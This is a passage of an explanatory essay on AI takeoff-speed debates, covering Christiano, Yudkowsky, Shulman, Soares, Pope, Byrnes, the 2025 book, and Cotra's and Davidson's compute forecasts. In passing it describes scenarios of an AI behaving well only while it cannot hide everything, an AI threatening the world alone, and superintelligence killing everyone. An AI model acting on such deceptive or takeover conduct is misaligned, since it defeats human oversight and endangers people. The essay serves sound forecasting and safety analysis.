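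This criticism is partly fair. Christiano did justify his default with the track record of other technologies, but he gave no curve for minds. A curve might not have settled much, though. Yudkowsky had drawn one in 2013, and its straight version is compatible with a continuous takeoff at almost any speed.

The human example proves that a very general mind is possible and suggests that such a mind is a short step from an ape's, but it doesn't show which kind of mind AI developers will find first. Suppose a mind that is useful in many fields can be built either by adding a few parts to something like an ape's brain or by learning shallow patterns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Evolution could not have tried the second way, because apes had no text to learn from. We therefore can't infer from evolution's history which way is easier for a company that can try both.

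Yudkowsky came close to accepting this. He wrote that gradient descent had opened another route into some fields, and that a different technology of thought might follow the gradual path that evolution had not taken. But he doubted that shallow systems would have time to transform the economy before someone built a deep one. That claim is about whether companies adopt one kind of AI faster than researchers discover another, and nothing similar happened in hominin evolution.

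The human example is still some evidence. It shows that minds can gain ability in many fields at once, so anyone who thought breadth could come only one field at a time should take sudden progress in AI more seriously.

### Ninety-five per cent of the brain technology

Christiano had claimed that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky called this inference "massively invalid". He argued that an earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas that a later one needs and still have far less than 95 per cent of its ability. Chimpanzees, he wrote, have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" that humans have but less than 10 per cent of the environmental impact. The Skeptic, a character he wrote in 2008, had made the same mistake by reasoning from shared genes to similar ability.

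Yudkowsky described several ways in which the step could fail. Ability might jump, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo used mostly familiar techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. The effects might also jump even if ability did not. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing still has a reason to behave well, which it loses once it can hide everything. An AI from six months before an intelligence explosion would not have completed 95 per cent of an explosion. Yudkowsky gave these examples only to show that the conclusion did not follow, and stressed that he was not forecasting any particular one.

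They do show that, but some of his other examples are weaker. He asked where to find the company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. A shop can serve its customers nearly as well as Amazon does and still lose most of them to it. The example is therefore evidence of how far a leading company can pull away from its rivals, which bears on whether a takeoff will be localized, but it isn't evidence that a slightly worse shop is useless.

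Christiano replied that his claim was about what systems can do, and that he had no strong view about systems with 90 per cent of the technology. If one AI could reach superintelligence in a day, he expected that another, years earlier, could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. Yudkowsky's point about ingredients doesn't refute that. But if similar ingredients don't guarantee similar performance, something else has to make performance rise smoothly. Christiano argued that competition does this, because many people spend a great deal of money trying to improve the same thing.

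### When would AI overtake its designers?

Christiano expected AI to take over AI research gradually. At some point AI tools would make the whole field twice as productive, and they might double its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it could double them in about a year, as human researchers could. He thought culture had similarly overtaken genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast.

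Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominin history intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could measure real progress in AI, because he didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires as methods improve, or how good the results are for a fixed budget.

The archaeological record gives Christiano's comparison some support. At Namorotukunan, toolmakers used much the same methods for 300,000 years. In that time, hominin brains would have grown by about 8 per cent at their average rate. So early technology does not seem to have changed much faster than the hominins who made it. Farming and industry spread far faster than genes could change. At some point in between, culture must have changed at the same speed as genes. But little of early culture survives except stone tools, and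 nobody can tell from them how abruptly the change came.

On 21 September, Christiano restated the question without referring to the economy. Even if an AI had to improve itself alone, he argued, people could still measure how well each new system improved AI without human help. He asked why these systems would make almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly make a great deal. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for predictions about global warming at the *Homo erectus* level.

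He presumably meant that a measure can stay at zero for a long time while whatever will eventually change it is developing. That is true of hominins and carbon dioxide, but it doesn't explain what would keep an AI's research ability at zero, which was Christiano's question.

The earlier equation for engineers and AI working together shows where they disagree. Engineers add improvement at a rate h, and an AI of ability x adds it at a rate gx. The AI overtakes the engineers when gx = h. If g is large, this happens while x is still small, so a very fast self-improver would have overtaken its designers while it was still weak. This is Christiano's argument, and it is correct if the AI's contribution grows with its ability from the beginning.

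Suppose that the AI lacks some necessary part and contributes nothing until x reaches 10. Let h be 1 unit per year and g be 50. If no part were missing, the AI would overtake the engineers within a week. With the part missing, the engineers work alone for ten years, and then the AI suddenly starts adding improvements 500 times as fast as they do. Yudkowsky's position requires something like this missing part. Humans are his reason for believing in it, but he did not say what it was.

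Cotra stated the disagreement more clearly by asking how long a given AI would take to reach superintelligence by itself. A weak enough system would never get there. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected the answer to drop from never to a fairly short time, while Christiano expected it to drop to a very long time and then keep falling. Christiano guessed that it might halve every year.

At that rate, cutting the time from two years to two hours would take about thirteen years, so an AI that needed two years would finish long before anyone could build one that needed two hours. For the two-hour version to come first, the time would have to fall by a factor of nearly 9,000 within two years. Yudkowsky also thought a couple of years was possible.

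Christiano's version is also fast. He expected AI's abilities to double about once a year until AI took over the research, after which doublings would take six months, three months and so on. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after AI took over would together take one year, though in practice some physical limit would stop the series. Astral Codex Ten's later essay *My AI Opinions* describes exponential growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete, but says nobody knows how fast recursive self-improvement will go.

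### Shulman's middle position

Shulman joined in on 21 September and agreed with parts of both views. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said that broadly human-level AI would mean an intelligence explosion in less than a year. But he expected AI to create much economic value before then, because systems less generally intelligent than humans would still have advantages such as vast experience.

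Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent most of this. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the delay came from getting permission to sell it. He therefore thought that world output would stay on trend until shortly before the end. Shulman identified large parts of the US economy that regulators mostly leave alone, including warehouses, robotic factories and software. Software by itself was worth nearly half a trillion dollars a year. Yudkowsky objected that Shulman had listed the favorable factors without saying how much to allow for disaster. Shulman answered that the historical growth figures already reflected a normal amount of stupidity.

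This answers the general complaint well, but it doesn't settle how governments would treat AI. The dispute also has little to do with the design of minds. If Yudkowsky were right about regulators, Christiano's four-year doubling might never happen even if AI improved smoothly.

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion the next day, Shulman explained why he did not expect a giant algorithmic leap. AI that helps people design better AI and chips could speed up progress enormously without one. For a single algorithm to leap far ahead of its predecessors at the same time would take a "separate, additional miracle", so he thought people should consider that combination less likely. He didn't think the history of human brains was strong evidence for such a leap, and he noted that AI had taken decades to pass through the human range in many fields where people had kept working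 on it.

Yudkowsky had already given part of an answer on 14 September, when he suggested that the first dangerous AI might be the first to pass a multiplication factor of 1, like the first nuclear reactor. If the leap sets off the explosion, their timing is no coincidence. This does not answer Shulman's objection that such large leaps are rare.

His position also shows that predicting a very fast takeoff doesn't depend much on the chimpanzee comparison, since he expected one within a year of human-level AI without any jump like the one from apes to humans.

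### Bridges, aeroplanes and minds

Much of the evidence that leaps are rare came from AI Impacts, which had looked for sudden jumps in the history of many technologies, including ships and bridges. Bensinger couldn't see why those cases should matter. In his view, either there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science about as well as people can, without enormous computing power, or there isn't. He saw no reason to expect bigger jumps in bridge length if such an algorithm exists.

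Cotra replied that the survey relied only on the assumption that people try hard to improve both bridges and AI. Ngo thought that past technologies also show how easily people can make progress with clever ideas, and how competitive innovation is. Shulman added that the ideas people had found so far, including those in computer science, were not concentrated in a few enormous discoveries.

None of this persuaded Yudkowsky. He pictured Christiano and Shulman at the time the first hominins appeared, measuring how high each species could fly to calculate how surprising it would be for a species to leave the atmosphere.

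Cotra's reply is right, but only about how a technology improves once it exists. When thousands of people work on the same product, good and bad ideas average out, and a single idea seldom changes the total much. This should hold for AI too once enough people are working on it. But we can't use it to predict how powerful the first working example of a new technology will be. Bensinger argued that this depends mostly on the technology's physical properties, and past technologies support his view. The first aeroplane made almost no difference to travel, but atomic bombs destroyed two cities within a month of the first test.

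The argument therefore depends on whether the crucial invention has already happened, which studying bridges or chimpanzees can't settle. Cotra explained that Christiano saw AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight as something like AlexNet, a neural network that made a big advance in image recognition in 2012. A growing industry had been improving the invention ever since. Yudkowsky thought AI's equivalent of the first flight was still to come.

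AI's own history offered mixed evidence. Christiano estimated from the ratings of Go programs that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was perhaps ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed this to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind, and he expected people to spend vastly more on anything close to transformative AI. Yudkowsky replied that important prototypes often appear outside the areas that get most of the money, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did when its funding was a tiny part of the world's spending on transport.

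### What would have counted against each side

Yudkowsky repeatedly said that events surprised people who reasoned like Christiano. Christiano objected that anyone who says this should be willing to make predictions, and offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Cotra suggested choosing a set of AI tests and betting on how many would see scores improve faster than the trend. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted that he and Christiano could agree on terms, because both would start by extending the same graphs.

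They made more progress when each described events that would make the other's view look better.

| Who named it | Event | Whose view it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | within a few years, one clever idea is worth more than a fourfold increase in computing | Yudkowsky's |
| Christiano | DeepMind matches Google's machine translation in 2022 with a tenth of the computing | Yudkowsky's |
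| Christiano | AI could run a factory that builds factories, but has only mild economic effects | Yudkowsky's |
| Christiano | AI can fully replace programmers, but total investment in improving it is still small | Yudkowsky's |
| Shulman | "huge kinks in loss graphs" for programming or difficult mathematics | Yudkowsky's |
| Yudkowsky | spending on one model passes $50 billion (weak sign) or reaches $10 trillion (strong sign) | Christiano's |
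| Yudkowsky | ordinary good programmers earn $20 million a year | Christiano's |
| Yudkowsky | world output grows by 10 per cent in a year, clearly because of AI | Christiano's |

A loss graph shows how a model's errors fall as developers give it more computing or data, and a kink is a sudden bend in the curve. Shulman meant a bend caused by one local discovery with a much bigger impact than the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view, though he did not predict them for the next three years in particular. The participants also discussed what it would mean if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before it sped up the economy much.

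The discussion soon turned to a past example that would have failed Christiano's fourfold test. The 2017 paper that introduced transformers had reported roughly a hundredfold saving in computation for English–German translation and a tenfold saving for English–French. When Christiano and colleagues looked up these figures during the conversation, he was surprised and counted them as evidence against his view. But he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, and said that a tenfold gain in translation by 2022 would count significantly against him.

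The next test case, in November, was EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of current AI outright. The blogger Gwern estimated the gain in efficiency at about fourfold, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a gain of that size mattered. Christiano thought the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold on the same problem, and that few people had been working on it.

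This defence is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse almost any surprise in a small field. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required the research that leads to world-changing AI to be in the mainstream, where companies are already making money. Christiano said that something like this was essential. He expected that research to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. He also said that as world-changing AI got closer, even one big success from a neglected area would seriously challenge his view, so his theory is testable, though the decisive tests come late.

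Shah, who had followed the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, explained why so few bets could be settled early. Both men started by extending trends, and both accepted that someone who understood the causes of a trend could sometimes see when it would change. They disagreed about whether a single ability lies behind the human impact on the world. Yudkowsky thought that one does, that chimpanzees lack it, and that AI will go from not having it at all to having it at human level or above. Christiano thought there are only rules of thumb that gradually become more general. Yudkowsky could therefore accept nearly everything Christiano predicted about the period before the ability appeared.

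Christiano pointed out that a bet on economic growth had the same problem, since Yudkowsky could not win it until the world ended. Yudkowsky said it would have some tiny value if Christiano declared him right six months before that.

A view that allows for almost anything can be true, but it gains little support from ordinary events. Suppose Christiano gives each year a 90 per cent chance of smooth AI progress, and Yudkowsky gives it 70 per cent. Each smooth year would multiply the odds in Christiano's favour by 9/7, and ten in a row would multiply them by about 12. One year with a big jump would multiply the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 3, cancelling more than four smooth years. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he accepted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view but warned that people who bet on trends lose more when a trend breaks than they gain while it lasts. Even a long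 run of smooth years would be weak evidence about the final step, since Yudkowsky never claimed that ordinary years would look like the change from chimpanzees to humans.

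## The sharp left turn and the objection that AI has no genetic bottleneck

The 2021 dialogues ended without agreement on whether humans owe their success to a single ability that chimpanzees lack. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described what might happen when an AI gained such an ability, an event he called a "sharp left turn". He expected some team's AI to start working well so far outside its training that it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He thought the AI would not need training in its most impressive skills, just as humans reached the Moon although evolution had never selected them for rocket engineering.

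Soares also predicted that the AI's alignment would not keep up with its abilities, just as people who understand genetic fitness still use condoms. That would make a sudden gain in ability more dangerous, but it isn't a reason to expect one.

He expected abilities to spread together because he thought many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. These lessons have a simple common structure, as arithmetic does, and he thought this was how natural selection could produce general intelligence without foresight. A common structure would explain why an AI's abilities are broad, but not why the AI should learn that structure suddenly instead of gradually.

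People often answered Soares with a version of Christiano's argument. They said that before a small team has an AI that can use biotechnology to kill everyone, a government or some other large organization will have one that is slightly worse at it. Soares replied that in the only real example of intelligence developing, the arrival of humans had "sharply kinked" the curves for abilities such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, in which humans with machines far outperform other animals.

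These are odd measures to choose. For nearly 300,000 years, neither *Homo sapiens* nor chimpanzees could fly, and the first balloonists, in 1783, had much the same brains as the first farmers. The sharp rise in altitude is therefore better evidence of accumulated knowledge than of a new kind of brain. Soares mentioned that critics would credit culture, but he did not answer the objection. One commenter asked whether raising a child would count as another real example of intelligence developing.

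Soares kept the one claim from Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that didn't require self-improvement. Humans became far more capable than other animals without ever understanding their own minds well enough to redesign them. An AI could similarly take a sharp left turn without changing its own code.

### What each generation loses

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, accepted that humans had taken a sharp left turn, but he thought his explanation for it did not apply to AI. His 2023 essay won first prize in Open Philanthropy's Worldviews contest.

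Pope distinguished the learning a brain does during one lifetime from the slow change natural selection makes to a species' genes. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned disappears, because learning doesn't alter the genes it passes on. This genetic bottleneck means that each generation has to start again from almost the same place.

Pope illustrated the size of the loss with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. If culture then lets people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, it will still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This speedup does not require a sudden improvement in the brain. In Pope's account, hominin brains had been improving smoothly all along, but this made little difference until learning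 could build up across generations.

Christiano had explained the gap by a change in what selection rewarded, but Pope's mechanism would work even if selection had rewarded the same traits throughout. It is closer to Yudkowsky's 2008 account, in which humans are the first animals to build on earlier inventions. Pope accepted that historical claim but rejected the forecast Yudkowsky drew from it.

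AI developers spend most of their computing on training one large model, and the training directly adjusts the parameters that the finished model will use. They don't give a model billions of steps of learning, make one small change to its design and then delete everything it learned. Pope doubted that OpenAI spent as much computing on tuning GPT-4's design as on the final training run. Researchers have also tried putting one learning process inside another. One method used 10 to 40 times more computing for the inner process than for the outer one, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

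Developers normally train each new model from scratch, without reusing the computing they spent on earlier ones. Pope answered that each leading model uses far more computing than the one before. If every model uses r times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/(r − 1) times as much as the newest. Perfect reuse would therefore add 11 per cent to the newest model's computing when r is 10 and at most double it when r is 2, far less than a factor of 100,000.

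This is a strong argument that AI training contains no hidden reserve of the kind Pope described, but his arithmetic is less convincing as history. The toolmakers at Namorotukunan used much the same methods for 300,000 years, or about 15,000 of Pope's generations. At his rate, culture should have advanced in that time as far as genes would in 1.5 billion generations. Presumably the toolmakers learned almost nothing that their parents hadn't known, so passing on their knowledge added little. Young chimpanzees also learn to use tools by watching their mothers, so what one generation learned was never entirely lost to the next. Pope's mechanism explains why culture could eventually advance faster than genes, but not when it would do so or how abruptly.

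Pope nevertheless drew the sweeping conclusion that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, nobody should mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. He imagined a car company run by insane space clowns who fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers can learn nothing from this about the safety of their own.

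### Does a known cause cancel the evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, replied that very few historical comparisons would survive such a strict rule. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) asked readers to imagine that civilization had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years. He wrote that it would seem crazy not to let that affect their expectations about AI. If a gradual history would have counted against a sharp left turn, the actual history must count at least slightly in its favour.

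The logic is sound, but the effect may be tiny. As with Christiano's explanation, the more likely the gap was to appear anyway, the less the human case can show about intelligence. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the bottleneck would have produced the gap can raise their confidence in jumpiness from 10 per cent to at most 11 per cent. Pope's title overstates the case by claiming that evolution provides no evidence, but readers who accept his history can reasonably say that it provides very little.

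Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible. AIs might contribute to AI research, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than humans. They might also gather their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expected either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture had, because neither would suddenly release a learner thousands of times faster than anything before it. He also expected abilities to spread only as far as the new data allowed. He thought humans became so versatile because science kept widening what each generation could learn, not because of a small change in the brain.

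Mowshowitz thought that both routes closely resembled the human one. AIs that improve AI training are like people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that collect data are like adults preparing lessons for children. He also saw no reason why a sharp turn should require a factor of billions. If an AI could do research as well as a person, running many copies at high speed could be enough to make research many times faster. He expected the takeoff to last years at most, compared with decades for the information age, centuries for the industrial age and millennia for the agricultural age.

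Mowshowitz argues in Hanson's style, with each era shorter than the last, but his conclusion is closer to Yudkowsky's. From the 2008 debate, he keeps the claim that a process which feeds on its own output can cause a sudden break, with humans as a precedent. But his comparison shows only that the two processes are similar in kind. Pope had already granted some of that similarity, and his main claim was about the size of the jump.

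### An AI that keeps learning

Mowshowitz highlighted a point made by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain: humans can learn by themselves, while the language models of 2023 could not. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters after training. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares the models of 2024 to people with a form of amnesia, who remember the distant past but not what someone told them yesterday. Pope was right that AI training does not lose much of what is learned, but much is lost when people use the trained model.

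The loss from models not learning during use is modest when measured in computing. If a company uses as much computing to run a model as to train it, letting the model learn from all that use would roughly double the computing spent on learning. Companies already recover some of the loss by training new models on the output of old ones.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argued that the growth of knowledge depends on more than how much information is passed on. People have to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. He thought Pope had explained the sharing at length but neglected the rest. If a group of mathematicians spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. They can do this because they can tell which ideas make sense, and they get better at it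 as they work.

AlphaZero could improve at chess without human help because the rules of the game determine who won. Proof-checking software can provide a similar check in mathematics. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such check, so an AI that taught itself these subjects would need good judgement of its own. Byrnes thought that the public models of the time could do little lasting selection and accumulation, but that later AIs would do both in every field. He guessed that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run and might take a couple of years.

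Byrnes sided with Pope against using natural selection as a model of AI training, having written *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* in 2021. He preferred to compare training to a human lifetime, and the programmers to a hypothetical designer of the human brain. He illustrated this with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans, leaves them alone in Africa 100,000 years ago and comes back today. Their brains have hardly changed, but they have transformed their surroundings faster and more wildly than anything else she has made. Byrnes added that she would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years.

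This is a good answer to the view that culture was a one-time gain that AI has already received. The step from no science to some science happened only once, but science has kept producing new knowledge. The story is much weaker evidence of suddenness, because almost any change looks sudden to someone who checks every 100,000 years. If Ev had visited every decade, she would have seen almost no change on most visits, and then rapid growth with many intermediate stages.

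### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes expected a far more abrupt takeoff from a kind of AI that nobody had yet built. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His evidence was the human brain, whose design has to fit into a rather small genome and differs from the chimpanzee brain by only a little evolution. With no further changes to that design, humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. He gave most of the credit to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he described as more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout.

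Byrnes thought it might take 30 person-years of work or less to make a new AI of this kind superintelligent once it did anything impressive. He estimated that it would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in no more than two years. He also guessed that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI to human level. Because the new AI would not start by imitating human writing, as language models do, it would have to work its way up to human understanding. He therefore expected most of the difficulty to come before the AI attracted much notice, and saw little reason for progress to slow at the human level.

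Christiano might answer that speed, copying and larger size would make the new AI useful well before it matched humans in other ways. Byrnes replied that a smooth takeoff requires some limit that is slow to improve and keeps the AI from superintelligence while still letting it be impressive, and he couldn't think of one. He agreed with Yudkowsky's 2008 conclusion that takeoff would be sudden and localized, but not that self-improvement would drive it. By the time an AI is excellent at AI research, he argued, it already has the general ability that matters, and improving itself would only shorten the end of an already short takeoff.

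The brain is weaker evidence for this than Byrnes suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares put the capacity of the human genome at about 750 megabytes, which limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but a design of that size could still be extremely complicated. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, are also a problem for his argument. They have a cortex built on much the same plan but have invented neither farming nor rockets, so a cortex isn't enough. The short step from apes to humans shows how little evolution had to add to an ape's brain, not how hard it would be for engineers to build one.

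Byrnes conceded that people seldom overlook a hugely profitable invention for long. But he noted that the Riemann hypothesis had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and suggested that a simple idea about intelligence might be just as hard to find.

### The 2025 book and its critics

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold. He and Soares were more confident in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the danger of superintelligence. The supplement's page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably" and describes the gap as evidence of at least one threshold effect, in which a little more of the same thing has a very different result, as when a nuclear reaction begins to sustain itself. The human brain is mostly a slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's,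 "three or four times larger", with no extra module for engineering, and the change was gradual.

That account keeps the 2008 claim that a modest change can have enormous effects. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept a good part of the argument from culture. They write that language and science may have been thresholds for humans but not for AIs, which had some of both from the beginning. An AI might instead take off when it gained better long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or the ability to build smarter AIs. They don't know which thresholds exist or how close AI is to any of them.

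They note that AI models can grow very quickly. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. A thousandfold increase is like making the jump from a chimpanzee's brain volume to a human's about six times in a row. The comparison is loose, since parameters are not brain tissue. Still, this growth made the models much more useful without opening a gap like the one between apes and humans, which is a reason to doubt that size alone could explain that gap.

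*Deep Differences* accepts a version of the genetic bottleneck argument. Natural selection can add only a few bits of information to the genome in each generation, while AI training adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is why the models of 2024 seemed shallow: training could fill them with vast numbers of patterns without making them think deeply. They call this a wild guess and admit that the models of 2025 were harder to describe as shallow. They also warn against ranking AI systems on a scale of animals, from insect to small mammal. The warning fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own 2013 thought experiment, in which engineers got AI to the level of *Homo erectus* before they got it to ours.

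The biggest change from 2008 is that their main conclusion no longer depends on the speed of takeoff. They think a very fast takeoff is "decently likely", but they expect superintelligence to kill everyone even if it arrives slowly. Thresholds matter to them because people might have little time left to act once the danger becomes obvious.

Critics of the book's use of evolution therefore wrote more about alignment than about takeoff. The book's fourth chapter compares AI training with natural selection to argue that developers won't get the motives they train for. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects that training is more like breeding, in which breeders choose the traits they want. Ngo had used breeding in 2020 to ask whether progress towards civilization could have been smoother, but the new essay applies it to what AIs will want. Carlsmith's *How human-like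 do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he presents as a critique of one of the book's central arguments, is also about motives.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of the AI company Mechanize, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that AI safety advocates had no standard argument or single text to which critics could respond. Soares had anticipated the charge of unfalsifiability in 2022. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he did not specify those levels and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them.

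## Compute-centric models: takeoff estimated without the hominin record

Arguments about why humans became so much more capable than chimpanzees provided few numbers for forecasting AI. From 2020, several researchers instead based their forecasts on quantities they could count or at least estimate, chiefly the computation that developers use to train an AI system. Compute-centric models estimate the speed of AI progress from this training compute, the improvement of algorithms and the share of research that AI can do. Some of these models still include a number drawn from human evolution, but only as one input among many.

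### Evolution as an amount of computation

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked its senior researcher Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train "transformative AI" with 2020 algorithms, and then when a project could afford that much computing. She defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

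Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making a brain. She estimated this in six ways, which she called anchors. The medians below are hers, as are the weights, which are taken from a visual guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median operations | Weight |
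|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | the brain's speed | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | the brain's speed and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the brain's speed | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the brain's speed and the length of a generation | 10³⁸ | 20% |
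| Evolution | computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The evolution anchor multiplies a length of time by a rate of computation. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's calculation. Animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, are so numerous that their nervous systems together do about as much computation as those of the animals with the largest brains. If 10²¹ nematodes each perform 10,000 operations per second, together they perform 10²⁵ per second, or 10⁴¹ over 10¹⁶ seconds.

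Yudkowsky had used evolution to argue that a small change can have enormous effects. Cotra's estimate includes no threshold or leap, and hominins hardly affect it. The six million years since the split from chimpanzees are 1 per cent of the total time, so at a constant rate they account for 1 per cent of the computation. Cotra did not use this to argue for a hard takeoff, though someone could, because a developer who had already run the computation up to the split would need only 1 per cent more to get from ape to human. Her figure can't support that argument, since most of the computation happened in worms that had nothing to do with hominin brains. The figure also leaves out the environment in which animals lived, which anyone repeating evolution on a computer would have to simulate.

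Cotra's forecast also relied on evolution in a second, less visible way. She noted that AI systems learned far less efficiently than people. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players train for a few. She thought natural selection had probably taken hundreds of millions of generations to make animals better learners, and that it took months or years in each generation for a change to prove helpful or not. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person might need equally slow feedback during training. She used the term "effective horizon length" for the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse.

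Cotra's median estimate rises from 10³¹ operations to 10³⁸, a factor of ten million, when the typical horizon increases from about half a minute to about a year. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and listed ways to shorten it, such as having people reward sensible steps before the outcome of the whole task is known.

### What the 2020 forecast missed

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound because he did not trust the anchors and expected someone to discover a new kind of AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objected that most of his criticism concerned assumptions about AI development that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. Training one giant model by brute force is an unusually expensive way to build AI, so the estimated date for it can serve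 as a rough upper limit even if someone finds a cheaper way first.

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought she had been right about most of what her critics disputed, including that AI would improve as developers used more computing power, but that she had expected it to arrive far too late. Using a 2025 report card by John Crox, he compared her forecast with the actual growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. She had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with computing power contributing a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3.0.

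Cotra's main mistake was to expect algorithms to improve by only about 30 per cent a year. Her chief source was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance at recognizing images had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not measure it directly, and chose a halving time of two to three years. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains, than on old and easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

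The error matters so much because it compounds each year. Alexander describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute would take about 22 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

The choice of anchors mattered far less. Alexander reports that removing all of them except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The evolution anchor, the most ambitious attempt to forecast AI from natural selection, could therefore have been left out with little effect. This may mean the forecast is robust, but Alexander admits that Cotra may simply have been lucky.

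Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports another objection, from the reader David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far AI algorithms lagged behind the brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they could not show how good AI algorithms were in 2020, as her estimate required.

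### From a date to a speed

Cotra's report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended her method to estimate how suddenly it will arrive. He credited Shulman with many of the core ideas, and his account of takeoff resembles Shulman's position in the 2021 dialogues, that AI speeds up AI research enormously without any single giant leap.

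Davidson starts the clock when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the mental work in the economy, weighted by what people were paid for it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. He stops the clock when AI could readily do all of it. The share of work AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three things:

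- how much the developer spends on computing;
- how many operations each dollar buys;
- how efficient the algorithms are.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all mental work would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI able to do a fifth of it would take 10³². The gap is a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. Takeoff lasts roughly as long as effective compute takes to grow by this factor.

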